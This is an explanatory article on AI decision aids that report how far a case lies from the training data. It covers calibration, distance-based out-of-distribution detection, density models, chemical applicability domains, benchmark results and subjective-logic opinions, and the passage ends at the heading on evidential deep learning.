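# Uncertainty-aware AI decision support: reporting how far a case resembles the training data and explaining the doubt to a person

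## What is an uncertainty-aware decision aid?

A decision aid is a computer system that gives a person a prediction or advice and leaves the decision to that person. Many decision aids use machine learning to derive a rule for new cases from past cases with known outcomes, called the training data. The rule will usually produce an answer for any input in the right format, even if the training data contained nothing like it. An uncertainty-aware decision aid also estimates how well the training data cover the case at hand, and shows the person how much doubt there is and where it comes from.

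Software for estimating bone age shows what can happen without that. Bone age measures how mature a child's skeleton is, and radiologists estimate it by comparing an X-ray of the hand with an atlas of typical images. In *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested a free web application that used a neural network trained on 12,612 X-rays of children's left hands. The network had won a 2017 competition of the Radiological Society of North America, with an average error of about four months. The researchers uploaded 50 hand X-rays, then 50 images each of children's elbows, adult chests, street numbers, human faces, flowers, cars and houses. The application returned a bone age for all 400 images without a warning, and it took about 1.1 seconds per image whether or not the image showed a hand.

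X-rays of the wrong body part are a more realistic worry than photographs of houses, because a labelling error can lead a radiology department to submit one, and the resulting bone age looks plausible. The application gave a mean bone age of 5.2 years for elbow X-rays of children who were 10.3 years old on average, and 11.2 years for chest X-rays of children between one and five. Yi and colleagues had no hand X-rays of the same children, so they compared these figures with the children's actual ages, but that choice is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

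The failure is avoidable, at least for this task. BoneXpert, a bone-age program that more than 200 hospitals use, rejects some images. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022), which the program's maker co-wrote, describes the check. The program outlines 21 bones of the hand separately, discards any bone with an unexpected shape or with an age far from the average of the others, and rejects the image if fewer than eight bones remain. It rejected 59 of 14,036 X-rays (0.4%) for this reason and another 84 for other reasons, mostly too much digital sharpening. The developers had also used these X-rays to train the program, so the rate could well be higher elsewhere. Martin and colleagues also point out that staff can easily learn not to upload a shoulder X-ray, but can't be expected to guess how the software will handle an image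 with inverted grey tones or two hands in it.

Some doctors complain that AI tools don't tell them when an answer is uncertain. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed eleven physicians in Belgium, seven of whom had already used AI in their practice. "The software will never say that it doesn't know", one radiologist said. Physicians repeatedly described tools that give an answer where they would stay unsure or keep several possibilities open. They hoped the software would help most in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, where they also trusted it least. The complaint comes from people who use these tools, though eleven interviews can't show how common it is.

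### The 2018 definition and its four cases

Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, call a system uncertainty-aware if it evaluates the uncertainty of each inference and communicates that uncertainty to the human decision maker, with an explanation of its source. The evaluation must consider how similar the current situation is to the training data and how much relevant training data there is. A program that measures uncertainty well but only records it in a log file does not meet this definition, nor does one that reports "low confidence" without giving a reason.

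The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the work, and its examples come from government work in policing, public health and peacekeeping. In one, a tropical disease breaks out in a polar region. Existing tools can identify the disease, but there are no past outbreaks in such a place to show how it will spread. The disease and the region are each familiar and only their combination is new, so this case is harder to detect than a flower among hand X-rays.

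A machine-learning model represents each case as a list of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a "feature space". Cases that the model represents in nearly the same way lie close together in this space, so distance gives a measure of similarity. Kaplan and colleagues draw a two-dimensional feature space with training cases from two classes, shown as crosses and circles, and place four new cases on it.

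One new case lies among many crosses and another among many circles. For each, the system should report a strong belief in the surrounding class and little uncertainty. A third case lies on the border between the classes, with many crosses and equally many circles around it. The system should put its belief in each class at about one half. Kaplan and colleagues want it to report low uncertainty here too, because the training data include many similar cases and show that they are split evenly between the classes. The fourth case lies far from all the training data, so the system should report little belief in either class and high uncertainty.

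The case on the border is ambiguous because it has many similar training cases whose outcomes disagree. The remote case is novel, with few or no similar training cases. A system that reports only a single probability might reasonably give both 50%, and the reader could not tell them apart, even though they call for different responses. A doctor who learns that a hundred similar patients split evenly knows the odds, and might order a different test that separates the two groups. If there were no similar patients, the software can't help with this one, and she would do better to rely on her own examination or ask a colleague.

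Statisticians call the two kinds of doubt aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from overlap between classes, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more relevant data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Heads and tails are equally likely before the toss, and studying the coin further will not change that. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up. The uncertainty is mainly aleatoric in ambiguous cases and mainly epistemic in novel ones. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, give a medical example of epistemic uncertainty. Breast cancer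 is more common in older women, so a diagnostic model may have few young patients in its training data and therefore little evidence for its predictions about them.

The words "of the same kind" matter in that definition because a new kind of measurement can remove doubt that looked irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Whether a doubt counts as aleatoric therefore depends on what one holds fixed.

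Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show this with a toy problem in which a learner has narrowed the possible explanations of its data to two, one where the answer is certainly yes and one where it is certainly no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it means how many explanations remain. A third definition ties it to the distance from the training data, so the toy problem has no answer until one knows how many training cases lie nearby. The picture of crosses and circles uses this third definition. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use these two terms for more concepts than two terms can express, which seems right. "Ambiguous" and "novel" are safer words for most purposes, since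 they describe the training cases around a new case without assuming a particular theory of uncertainty.

### Why an ordinary confidence score misses the novel case

Most classifiers already produce a confidence score, which is the probability the system attaches to its answer. Because this score looks like a measure of doubt, a reader may ask why a decision aid would need anything else.

One way to check confidence scores is to measure their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that calls a doctor whenever it puts the chance of an error above 5%. If its confidence scores are too low, the doctor wastes time on cases the system had right, and if they are too high, patients get the wrong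 treatment. But calibration is an average over a population of cases, so a model that ignored every patient's details and gave each of them the overall rate of the disease would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling sick patients from healthy ones. Good calibration on cases that resemble the training data also does not guarantee good calibration on cases that don't.

A small example shows how badly this can go. Take a model with one feature, x, that gives the probability of a "yes" as

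p = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

This is a logistic model, one of the most common tools in statistics. Suppose all its training cases had x between −2 and 2 and it fits them well. At x = 0, the boundary between the classes, p is 0.5. At x = 1 it is 0.88, and at x = 2, the edge of the data, it is 0.98. At x = 10 the formula gives 0.999999998, or odds of nearly 500 million to one, but the closest training case is at least 8 units away, twice the width of the training range. Even if the true outcomes switched from "yes" to "no" at x = 5, the model would fit its training data equally well.

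The formula measures how far a case lies from the border between the classes. Within the training range, this distance is a sensible guide because errors cluster near the border, and the score correctly marks a case at x = 0 as ambiguous. Beyond the training range, a case can be far from both the border and all the data. Its distance from the border raises the score, and nothing in the formula lowers the score to account for its distance from the data.

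Allowing for some doubt about the steepness of the curve doesn't help much either. If the data allowed any value between 1 and 3 in place of the 2 in the exponent, the probability at x = 10 would still be above 0.9999 for every value in that range. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty (how close the learned model is to the best model of its type) and model uncertainty (whether the type is right). At x = 10 almost all of the doubt is about whether a logistic curve still holds so far out, which averaging over logistic curves can't reveal.

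Modern neural networks are far more flexible than a logistic curve, but a large family of them also becomes highly confident far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network divides the feature space into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula within each. A straight line going outward eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the class scores change at a constant rate, the gap between the highest score and the rest widens, and the confidence approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network. They also showed that radial basis function networks,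 which compute their scores from the distances to stored points, instead give all classes roughly equal probabilities when a case is far from every point.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, and pixel brightness cannot, so for medical images the evidence has to come from experiments. Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis*, trained several networks to detect COVID-19 on 351 chest X-rays. All of them were right about 80% of the time on similar images. When given X-rays of shoulders and hands, an ordinary network classified a shoulder as COVID-19 with high confidence, and so did a Bayesian network, a type designed to express uncertainty. The method proposed in the paper, which compares a new image with neighbouring training images, gave far fewer such answers. The experiment is close to a worst case because there was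 so little training data.

Larger models do not solve the problem, although the evidence is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, first clean and then with simulated disturbances such as cloud. On two of the datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points for clean images. Under heavy cloud it rose to 44 points for models trained on satellite and aerial imagery and to 25 for models trained on everyday photographs. At the worst cloud level, average accuracy fell to 15%, and a rule meant to withhold low-confidence answers still let nearly all answers through. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the calibration of recent general-purpose image models held up or even improved on altered images. This is partly because these models start out too cautious, and unfamiliar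 images raise their confidence relative to their accuracy, so the two errors offset each other. It would be unwise to rely on this in a hospital, because the resulting score still contains no information about whether the training data covered the case.

### What the proposal assumes

The argument for uncertainty-aware decision aids depends on three claims: a system can measure how similar a case is to its training data, it can identify the source of its uncertainty, and people make better decisions when they know both.

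Measuring similarity works for telling a hand X-ray from a photograph of a flower, but choosing the feature space is difficult. Moving a hand a centimetre to the left changes nearly every pixel, while an X-ray of an elbow may have the same overall brightness as one of a hand. Kaplan and colleagues accept that the raw data are most likely the wrong space and that someone has to find one that ignores irrelevant variation, but they leave open how to find it.

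To trace doubt to its source, a system must at least be able to tell an ambiguous case from a novel one. This is easy on a drawing of crosses and circles but harder in practice. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues review, a wide range of methods produced separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the two estimates rose and fell almost in step, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (1 would mean an identical ordering). A person who saw both numbers would have learned little more than from one.

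An uncertainty-aware decision aid is worth building only if information about uncertainty helps people make better decisions. Bhatt and colleagues describe two errors that such information might correct: over-reliance, where people follow wrong advice, and under-reliance, where they reject advice that is right. They also warn that doctors may start to override a tool every time if the error bars on its cancer predictions are so wide that many healthy patients fall within them. Kaplan and colleagues support their optimism with an invented story about a commander who chooses a supply route through a divided city. In the story, the tool's warning leads the commander's team to check the camera footage, and the convoy gets a heavier escort. Their 2018 paper does not include a test with real decision makers.

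## How can a system measure how far a case lies from its training data?

On the drawing of crosses and circles, a reader can see which new case is far from the training cases. A real model may represent each case with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the system needs a formula to measure the distance. In a neural network, these numbers usually come from the last layer before the class scores. The formulas below work on any list of numbers, including a patient's raw measurements, but the results depend heavily on which list the developer picks.

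### Distance to the nearest training cases

One simple measure is the distance to the k-th nearest training case. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied it to image networks. The network first turns every training image into a list of features, φ(x). The system divides each list by its length, so that only its direction counts:

z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖

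It does the same for the new image, computes the ordinary straight-line distance from the result, z*, to every stored training image, and sorts these distances. The score is the k-th smallest:

r_k = ‖z* − z_(k)‖

Here z_(k) is the k-th closest training image. With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled training image would make any new case near it look familiar. With a larger k, a new case counts as familiar only if several training cases lie nearby. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They found that the method worked poorly on an ordinary classifier's features when they did not divide each feature vector by its length.

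The system has to keep the features of all its training cases, but it can then show the neighbours to a person. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, built a confidence score from them, partly for operators who supervise a ship's autopilot. In its simplest version, the system finds the k most similar past cases, counts those in which its present advice would have been right (a) and those in which it would have been wrong (b), and reports

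C = (a − b)/k.

If the advice fits eight of the ten nearest cases, C is 0.6. A sentence beside the score states how many similar past cases the system found and in how many of them the advice was correct. But the count does not measure how far away the neighbours are. Even the most remote case has ten nearest neighbours, and if they all belong to one class, C is 1. The count can detect an ambiguous case, but the system also needs the distance r_k to detect a novel one.

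### Distance to class centres and the Mahalanobis distance

A system can also store one point per class, the average of that class's training cases, and score a new case by its distance to the nearest of these points. In *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, Lee and Tok (2025) derived a confidence score from such distances for a decision aid in stroke rehabilitation.

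Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, which is a mistake when features vary together. Suppose a model uses the height and weight of adults, each standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. A tall, heavy patient at (2, 2) and a tall, light patient at (2, −2) are both √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 units from the centre. The training data include plenty of tall people and plenty of light people, but hardly anyone as tall and as light as the second patient.

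The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For a case x and a centre μ it is

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²)/(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.8, the denominator is 0.36. For the tall, heavy patient, d² = (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.44, so d is about 2.1. For the tall, light patient, d² = (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40, so d is about 6.3.

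The training cases form a long, narrow cloud, with a standard deviation of 1.34 along its length and 0.45 across it. The same 2.83 units are therefore 2.1 standard deviations along the cloud but 6.3 across it. If the features follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 11% of people lie at least as far out as the first patient, and about two in a billion lie at least as far out as the second. Checking height and weight separately would not distinguish the two patients.

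Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the usual way to compute the Mahalanobis distance for classifiers. The system computes the average features of each class, subtracts the class average from each training case's features, and computes a single covariance matrix from the differences. For a new case, it uses this matrix to compute the distance to each class average and keeps the smallest. This method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve and spread around their average in the same way in every class.

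These assumptions often fail, so the Mahalanobis distance can be erratic. Sun and colleagues compared it with their neighbour distance on one network trained on CIFAR-10. They set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. Across five sets of unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis distance let through 38% on average, with a range of 6% to 84%. The neighbour distance let through 29% on average, with a range of 19% to 48%.

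Müller and Hein trace much of this to the length of the feature lists. In the networks where the Mahalanobis distance worked badly, length varied far more between images than it would under a bell curve, and images with short lists got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Single-colour images, such as plain black ones, often produce short lists, so they could be mistaken for familiar images. One network with 87.1% accuracy on ordinary images missed 58% of the unfamiliar ones, while a less accurate network missed 31%. Müller and Hein therefore divide each list by its length before computing anything, as Sun and colleagues had done for the neighbour distance. This improved detection consistently across 44 networks. Some of the neighbour distance's earlier advantage probably came from this step.

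### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that compares the predicted class with its closest rival. The system first removes from each class the share of training cases with the fewest close neighbours, because these may be outliers or errors. It then measures the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining case of each class, and computes

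trust score = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one)/(distance to the predicted class).

If the predicted class is 2 units away and the nearest other class is 6, the score is 3. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.33, and the classifier has chosen a class although another is much closer. The score can be computed from any representation of the data, so it doesn't require access to the classifier's inner workings.

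Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier on cases with a high trust score and probably disagrees on cases with a low one. A high score does not guarantee a correct answer, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap. In their experiments, the trust score identified correct answers better than the classifier's own confidence when there were a small or moderate number of features. With very many features, the advantage was less certain and depended on which layer of the network supplied them.

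Because the trust score is a ratio, it also doesn't show how far a case is from either class. If two classes are 10 units apart, a case halfway between them scores 5/5 = 1, and a case 1,000 units beyond one of them scores 1,010/1,000 = 1.01. These scores are almost the same, but the first case is ambiguous if both classes are common around it, while the second is certainly novel. The trust score is useful for finding doubtful predictions, but a system that has to tell a person which kind of doubt applies also needs a measure of distance.

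### Density models and reconstruction error

Another approach is to train a density model, which assigns every possible input a density, p(x), that should be high where training cases are frequent and low where they are rare. The system would then decline any case whose density is below a chosen threshold. This seems to suit a decision aid, and it doesn't require choosing a distance measure.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density models can fail badly at this task. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means the model rates an image as more likely. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46, and the house numbers averaged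 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300 in favour of the house numbers. Two other types of density model also rated the house numbers as more likely. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate animals and vehicles as more likely.

A case can have high density without being typical. If cases have 3,072 independent features that each follow a bell curve, the density is highest at the centre, where every feature has its average value. But thousands of features are very unlikely to all be close to average at once, so nearly all cases lie about 55 standard deviations from the centre. A bland image near the centre can therefore have a higher density than any real training image. Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model suggests a similar cause for the high density of house-number photographs,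 which vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles and so fall closer to the centre.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better density model wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose familiar cases follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign cases follow one around 2. A perfect model of the familiar cases gives −2 and 2 the same density, although a case at 2 is far more likely to be foreign. A bad model centred far to the left would separate the two groups better. This objection is fair if the aim is to recognise one particular foreign population. But if the aim is to identify where a decision aid has little evidence, there is good reason for caution at −2 as well.

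Reconstruction error relies on compression. A network reduces the input to a few features, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from them. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, the score is the sum of the differences over all features:

u = |x₁ − x̂₁| + |x₂ − x̂₂| + … + |x_n − x̂_n|.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) name two assumptions behind using a decoder's ability to rebuild a case to measure how far it lies from the training data. The first is that the model predicts well for cases similar to its training data and badly for others. The second is that the decoder also rebuilds similar cases well and others badly. This second assumption is doubtful for very simple inputs, which may be easy to rebuild even if the training data contained nothing like them.

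Wang and colleagues tested a version of reconstruction error that gives more weight to the features that matter most for the prediction. They measured its AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one; guessing would score 50%. On lung cancer data, the weighted reconstruction error reached 83.5%, and an uncertainty score computed from the model's ordinary probabilities reached 81.4%. On colorectal cancer data, both reached 81.2%. Given the margins of error, neither comparison shows an advantage for reconstruction error. Its main attraction may be that it is a sum with one term per feature, which can help explain the doubt.

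### Turning a distance into a readable number

A doctor would struggle to interpret a Mahalanobis distance of 6.3 on its own, and what counts as a large distance depends on the feature space. If the features are independent and each follows a bell curve, 6.3 is extreme with two features but about average with 40.

The remedy is to rank the new case against cases that the developers set aside and did not use for training. Suppose there are n held-out cases, and m of them lie at least as far out as the new one. The p-value is

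p = (m + 1)/(n + 1).

If 9 of 999 held-out cases lie at least as far from the training data as the new case, p = (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. The system can tell the doctor that about one in a hundred ordinary cases is at least this unusual.

The "+ 1" counts the new case along with the others. If the new case comes from the same population as the 999 held-out cases, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the ten most remote is 1%. This holds for any distance measure and any data distribution. The comparison cases need to be held out because the centres and covariances fit the training cases better than new ones, and a training case is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. Ranking against the training data would therefore make many ordinary new patients look unusual.

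The same ranking can produce a cut-off. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a common method that computes the k-th neighbour distance for every reference case, sorts the distances, and treats a new case as foreign if its own distance exceeds a chosen share of them. The paper ranks the reference cases themselves, without a held-out set. A p-value leaves the cut-off open, which is useful because the right one depends on the consequences of declining a case.

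A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of ordinary cases lie at least that far from the training data, not that there is a 99% chance that the case is foreign or the answer is wrong. A clinic that sees 1,000 ordinary patients a day will get about ten values at or below 0.01. With 999 held-out cases, the p-value can't go below 0.001, so a program for hand X-rays may give 0.001 to both an elbow X-ray and a photograph of a flower. "Ordinary" means ordinary for the place that supplied the held-out cases, so a hospital with older patients may get far more low values than the developers did.

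### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemical regulators have used a formal version of this idea for more than twenty years. A structure-activity model, or (Q)SAR, predicts a property of a substance, such as whether it causes mutations, from its chemical structure. The member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five pieces of information that should accompany such a model when regulators consider it, including "a defined domain of applicability". According to the explanatory note in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), these models simplify, so each can make reliable predictions only for certain types of chemical structure, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action.

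Under the European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, a company may use a model's result in place of a test only if the substance falls within the model's applicability domain. REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)* lists three other conditions: the model must be scientifically valid, the result must suit its purpose, and the company must document the method.

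OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) has regulators assess each prediction separately, because "even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions in certain conditions". The developer describes the model on one standard form, and the company reports the prediction on another. An assessor then uses a checklist to judge whether the input was correct, whether the substance lies within the model's domain, whether the prediction is reliable, and whether it suits the purpose. The assessor can rate the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high, and items carry different weights. The purpose determines how much overall uncertainty is acceptable, so a regulator might accept a prediction for one use and reject it for another. The framework's second edition adds a form for results that combine several predictions. *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*, by the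 British expert committee COM, builds on the same principles.

The simplest way to check the domain is to compare each property of the substance with the range in the training data. If the molecular weights of the training substances ran from 100 to 500, a substance with a weight of 900 would be outside that range. As in the height and weight example, this check misses a new combination of properties if each one is within its range. A second check is to look for parts of the molecule that no training substance contained.

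Mechanism is harder to check by computer. Two substances may look alike on every property in the model and still harm the body in different ways. No distance computed from those properties could reveal the difference, but an expert who knows the chemistry might. The chemical regulators' procedure allows for expert judgment, because the calculated domain is only one of the things an assessor considers. Most decision aids in medicine could at least borrow the practice of stating in writing which patients the model is for and checking each patient against that statement.

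### Unlike cases with the same features

A distance measure can only detect differences that the features preserve. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and its training doesn't require it to keep any others. Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC, here the chance that a dog scored as farther from the training data than an image from a familiar class, was 53.7%. The network was not trained to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them nearly the same features. A system built on this network would find hundreds of close neighbours for a dog and report plenty of evidence.

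Networks with more classes learn more varied features, but the problem persists. To estimate the best possible performance, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. A real detector could not do this because it would not have the foreign images in advance. Even with one of the largest image networks available, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is somewhat too strong because their classifier could use only linear combinations of features, and a more flexible one might have found further differences.

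Uninformative features also cause errors. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated familiar images from one foreign set, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one foreign set could make detection worse on others, and a developer cannot know which foreign cases will turn up. No single feature space seems able to exclude irrelevant variation for every kind of novelty, because a difference that is irrelevant to one kind may be the only sign of another.

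Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived, because distance in feature space shows whether a case's features are unusual, when the real question is whether the case comes from a different population. For a decision aid, whether the features are unusual matters more. A patient from another country may closely resemble many training patients, and a warning about the patient's country would then help the doctor little. The dog example is a more serious objection, because there the features make the case look more similar to the training data than it is. A developer can reduce that risk by measuring distance in features from a broader model, or by also measuring it in the raw measurements.

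### Benchmark results for near and far cases

Researchers test these measures on collections of familiar and foreign images. OpenOOD, the most common benchmark, divides the foreign images into "near" ones, which resemble the familiar classes in meaning or appearance, and "far" ones, which differ from them more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). In the main version, the familiar images come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The near images show objects from other, similar categories, and the far ones include plants from a nature website and close-ups of textures.

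Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, tested 18 detection methods on several networks. The table gives their results for four methods on ResNet-50, an older, widely used design, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. "Missed" is the share of foreign images that are accepted when the cut-off accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | Network | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near missed | Far missed |
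|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence score | ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 85.2% | 66% | 51% |
| k-th neighbour distance | ResNet-50 | 68.6% | 90.3% | 74% | 34% |
| Mahalanobis distance | ResNet-50 | 55.4% | 74.1% | 85% | 63% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 95.1% | 69% | 20% |
| Ordinary confidence score | ViT-B/16 | 73.5% | 86.0% | 82% | 52% |
| k-th neighbour distance | ViT-B/16 | 73.9% | 90.7% | 71% | 32% |
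| Mahalanobis distance | ViT-B/16 | 79.0% | 92.7% | 66% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | ViT-B/16 | 79.9% | 93.3% | 66% | 25% |

For far images, normalised Mahalanobis distance is clearly better than the ordinary confidence score. For near images the benefit is much smaller, and on ResNet-50 the confidence score does better than all three distances. Dividing by length raises the Mahalanobis result for far images on ResNet-50 from 74% to 95%.

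A miss rate of 66% is poor in practice. Suppose a system receives 1,000 images, 20 of which are near cases. With that cut-off, it flags about 7 of the 20 near cases and 49 of the 980 familiar images, so only about one flag in eight is correct.

Shin and Kim attribute the gap between near and far images to the features they activate. A far image mostly fails to activate the features typical of its predicted class, while a near image activates them much as a real member of the class does. An earlier correction, the relative Mahalanobis distance, also fits a single bell curve to all training cases and subtracts the distance to it, which removes variation that all classes share. Shin and Kim instead pick the 16 directions in which each class is most active and compute a Mahalanobis distance within them, using only that class's spread. Adding this signal improved detection of near images for all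 18 methods on all seven networks they tried. But on the three main networks, the best AUROC for near images was still below 82%, and every combination missed more than 60% of them.

Larger or differently trained networks can do much better on some near images. Müller and Hein report that normalised Mahalanobis distance on the large network ConvNeXtV2-L missed 18.4% of the images in NINCO, the easier of the benchmark's two near sets. But a different kind of detector, which relies on a model trained on captioned images, missed 61% of NINCO and 18% of the textures, according to *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026).

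No method performs best in every setting. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. The type of foreign image explained 34% of the variation in the results, and the pairing of method and network explained another 21%. Networks that were more accurate on familiar images were not reliably better at detecting foreign ones. Some modern training techniques raise accuracy but also compress the feature space, so that familiar and foreign images overlap more. The top method in a published ranking may therefore perform worse than expected on a network trained differently from those in the ranking.

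Near benchmarks can also be badly constructed. Some researchers take one class from a data set and treat it as foreign. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) points out that if the data used to fit the detector included that class, the score reflects this contamination as well as the quality of the method. Nearly all of these results concern photographs of objects, so they are a rough guide to medical images and a weaker one to tables of patient data.

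### Unusual cases and wrong answers

People who use a decision aid mostly want to know whether its answer is right, and distance is only indirect evidence of that. Krumpl and colleagues also tested how well three methods separate right from wrong answers on familiar images. The ordinary confidence score reached an AUROC of 85% and the k-th neighbour distance 63%. GRAM, a method based on feature statistics from several layers, reached 50%, no better than chance, although it was among the best at detecting foreign images. A system should therefore use both a confidence score and a distance, because replacing the score with a distance would remove much of its ability to warn about ordinary mistakes.

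The opposite error is to treat every unusual case as a likely mistake. Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. In one, the case belongs to a class that the model has never seen, so no available answer can be right. In the other, the right answer is still available but the input looks different, as with a noisy image or a scan from another hospital's machine. Developers try to make models give the same answer despite such differences. If they succeed, a doctor alerted by a large distance spends time on a case that the model would have got right.

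One technique for improving detection trains the model to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it improved the detection of most unseen classes but cut accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. Developers therefore have to test whether a large distance predicts errors in each application. They can sort cases with known outcomes by distance and compare the error rates, provided that some of those cases come from outside the setting where they trained the model.

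## Can a neural network be trained to report how little evidence it has?

A developer adds a distance measure to a finished classifier as a separate calculation. Developers can instead train the network to output an amount of evidence along with its answer. Most work on this takes its output format from subjective logic, computer scientist Audun Jøsang's system for reasoning with uncertain probabilities.

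### Opinions computed from counts

In subjective logic, an opinion consists of a belief in each possible outcome plus an uncertainty, and these numbers add up to 1. Kaplan and colleagues compute them from counts. Suppose there are K possible outcomes, and outcome k occurred n_k times in comparable past cases. Then

α_k = n_k + 1 and s = α_1 + α_2 + … + α_K,

b_k = n_k/s and u = K/s,

where b_k is the belief in outcome k and u is the uncertainty. The total s is the number of past cases plus K. The added 1s express a starting assumption that every set of probabilities is equally plausible. The best single estimate of the probability of outcome k is α_k/s, which is the belief b_k plus an equal share of the uncertainty.

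With two outcomes, "yes" and "no", three sets of counts give these opinions:

| Past cases (yes, no) | s | Belief in yes | Belief in no | Uncertainty | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 0 | 20 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 9, 9 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two rows are an ambiguous case and a novel case. They have the same probability but call for different responses, and the uncertainty distinguishes them. Each opinion corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads weight over the possible values of the true probability. With nine cases of each class, 95% of the weight lies between 0.29 and 0.71, compared with 0.025 and 0.975 when there are no cases.

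The uncertainty also depends on the number of possible outcomes. Eighteen past cases give u = 0.1 with two outcomes but u = 10/28 ≈ 0.36 with ten, so uncertainty figures from tools that distinguish different numbers of diseases are not directly comparable.

Counting the evidence about a coin is simple because all tosses are comparable. No two patients are alike, so somebody has to decide which past patients to count. A system could count those within a fixed distance of the new patient, but it would have to store its training data. Kaplan and colleagues wanted a network that produces suitable counts without storing the data.

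### Evidential deep learning

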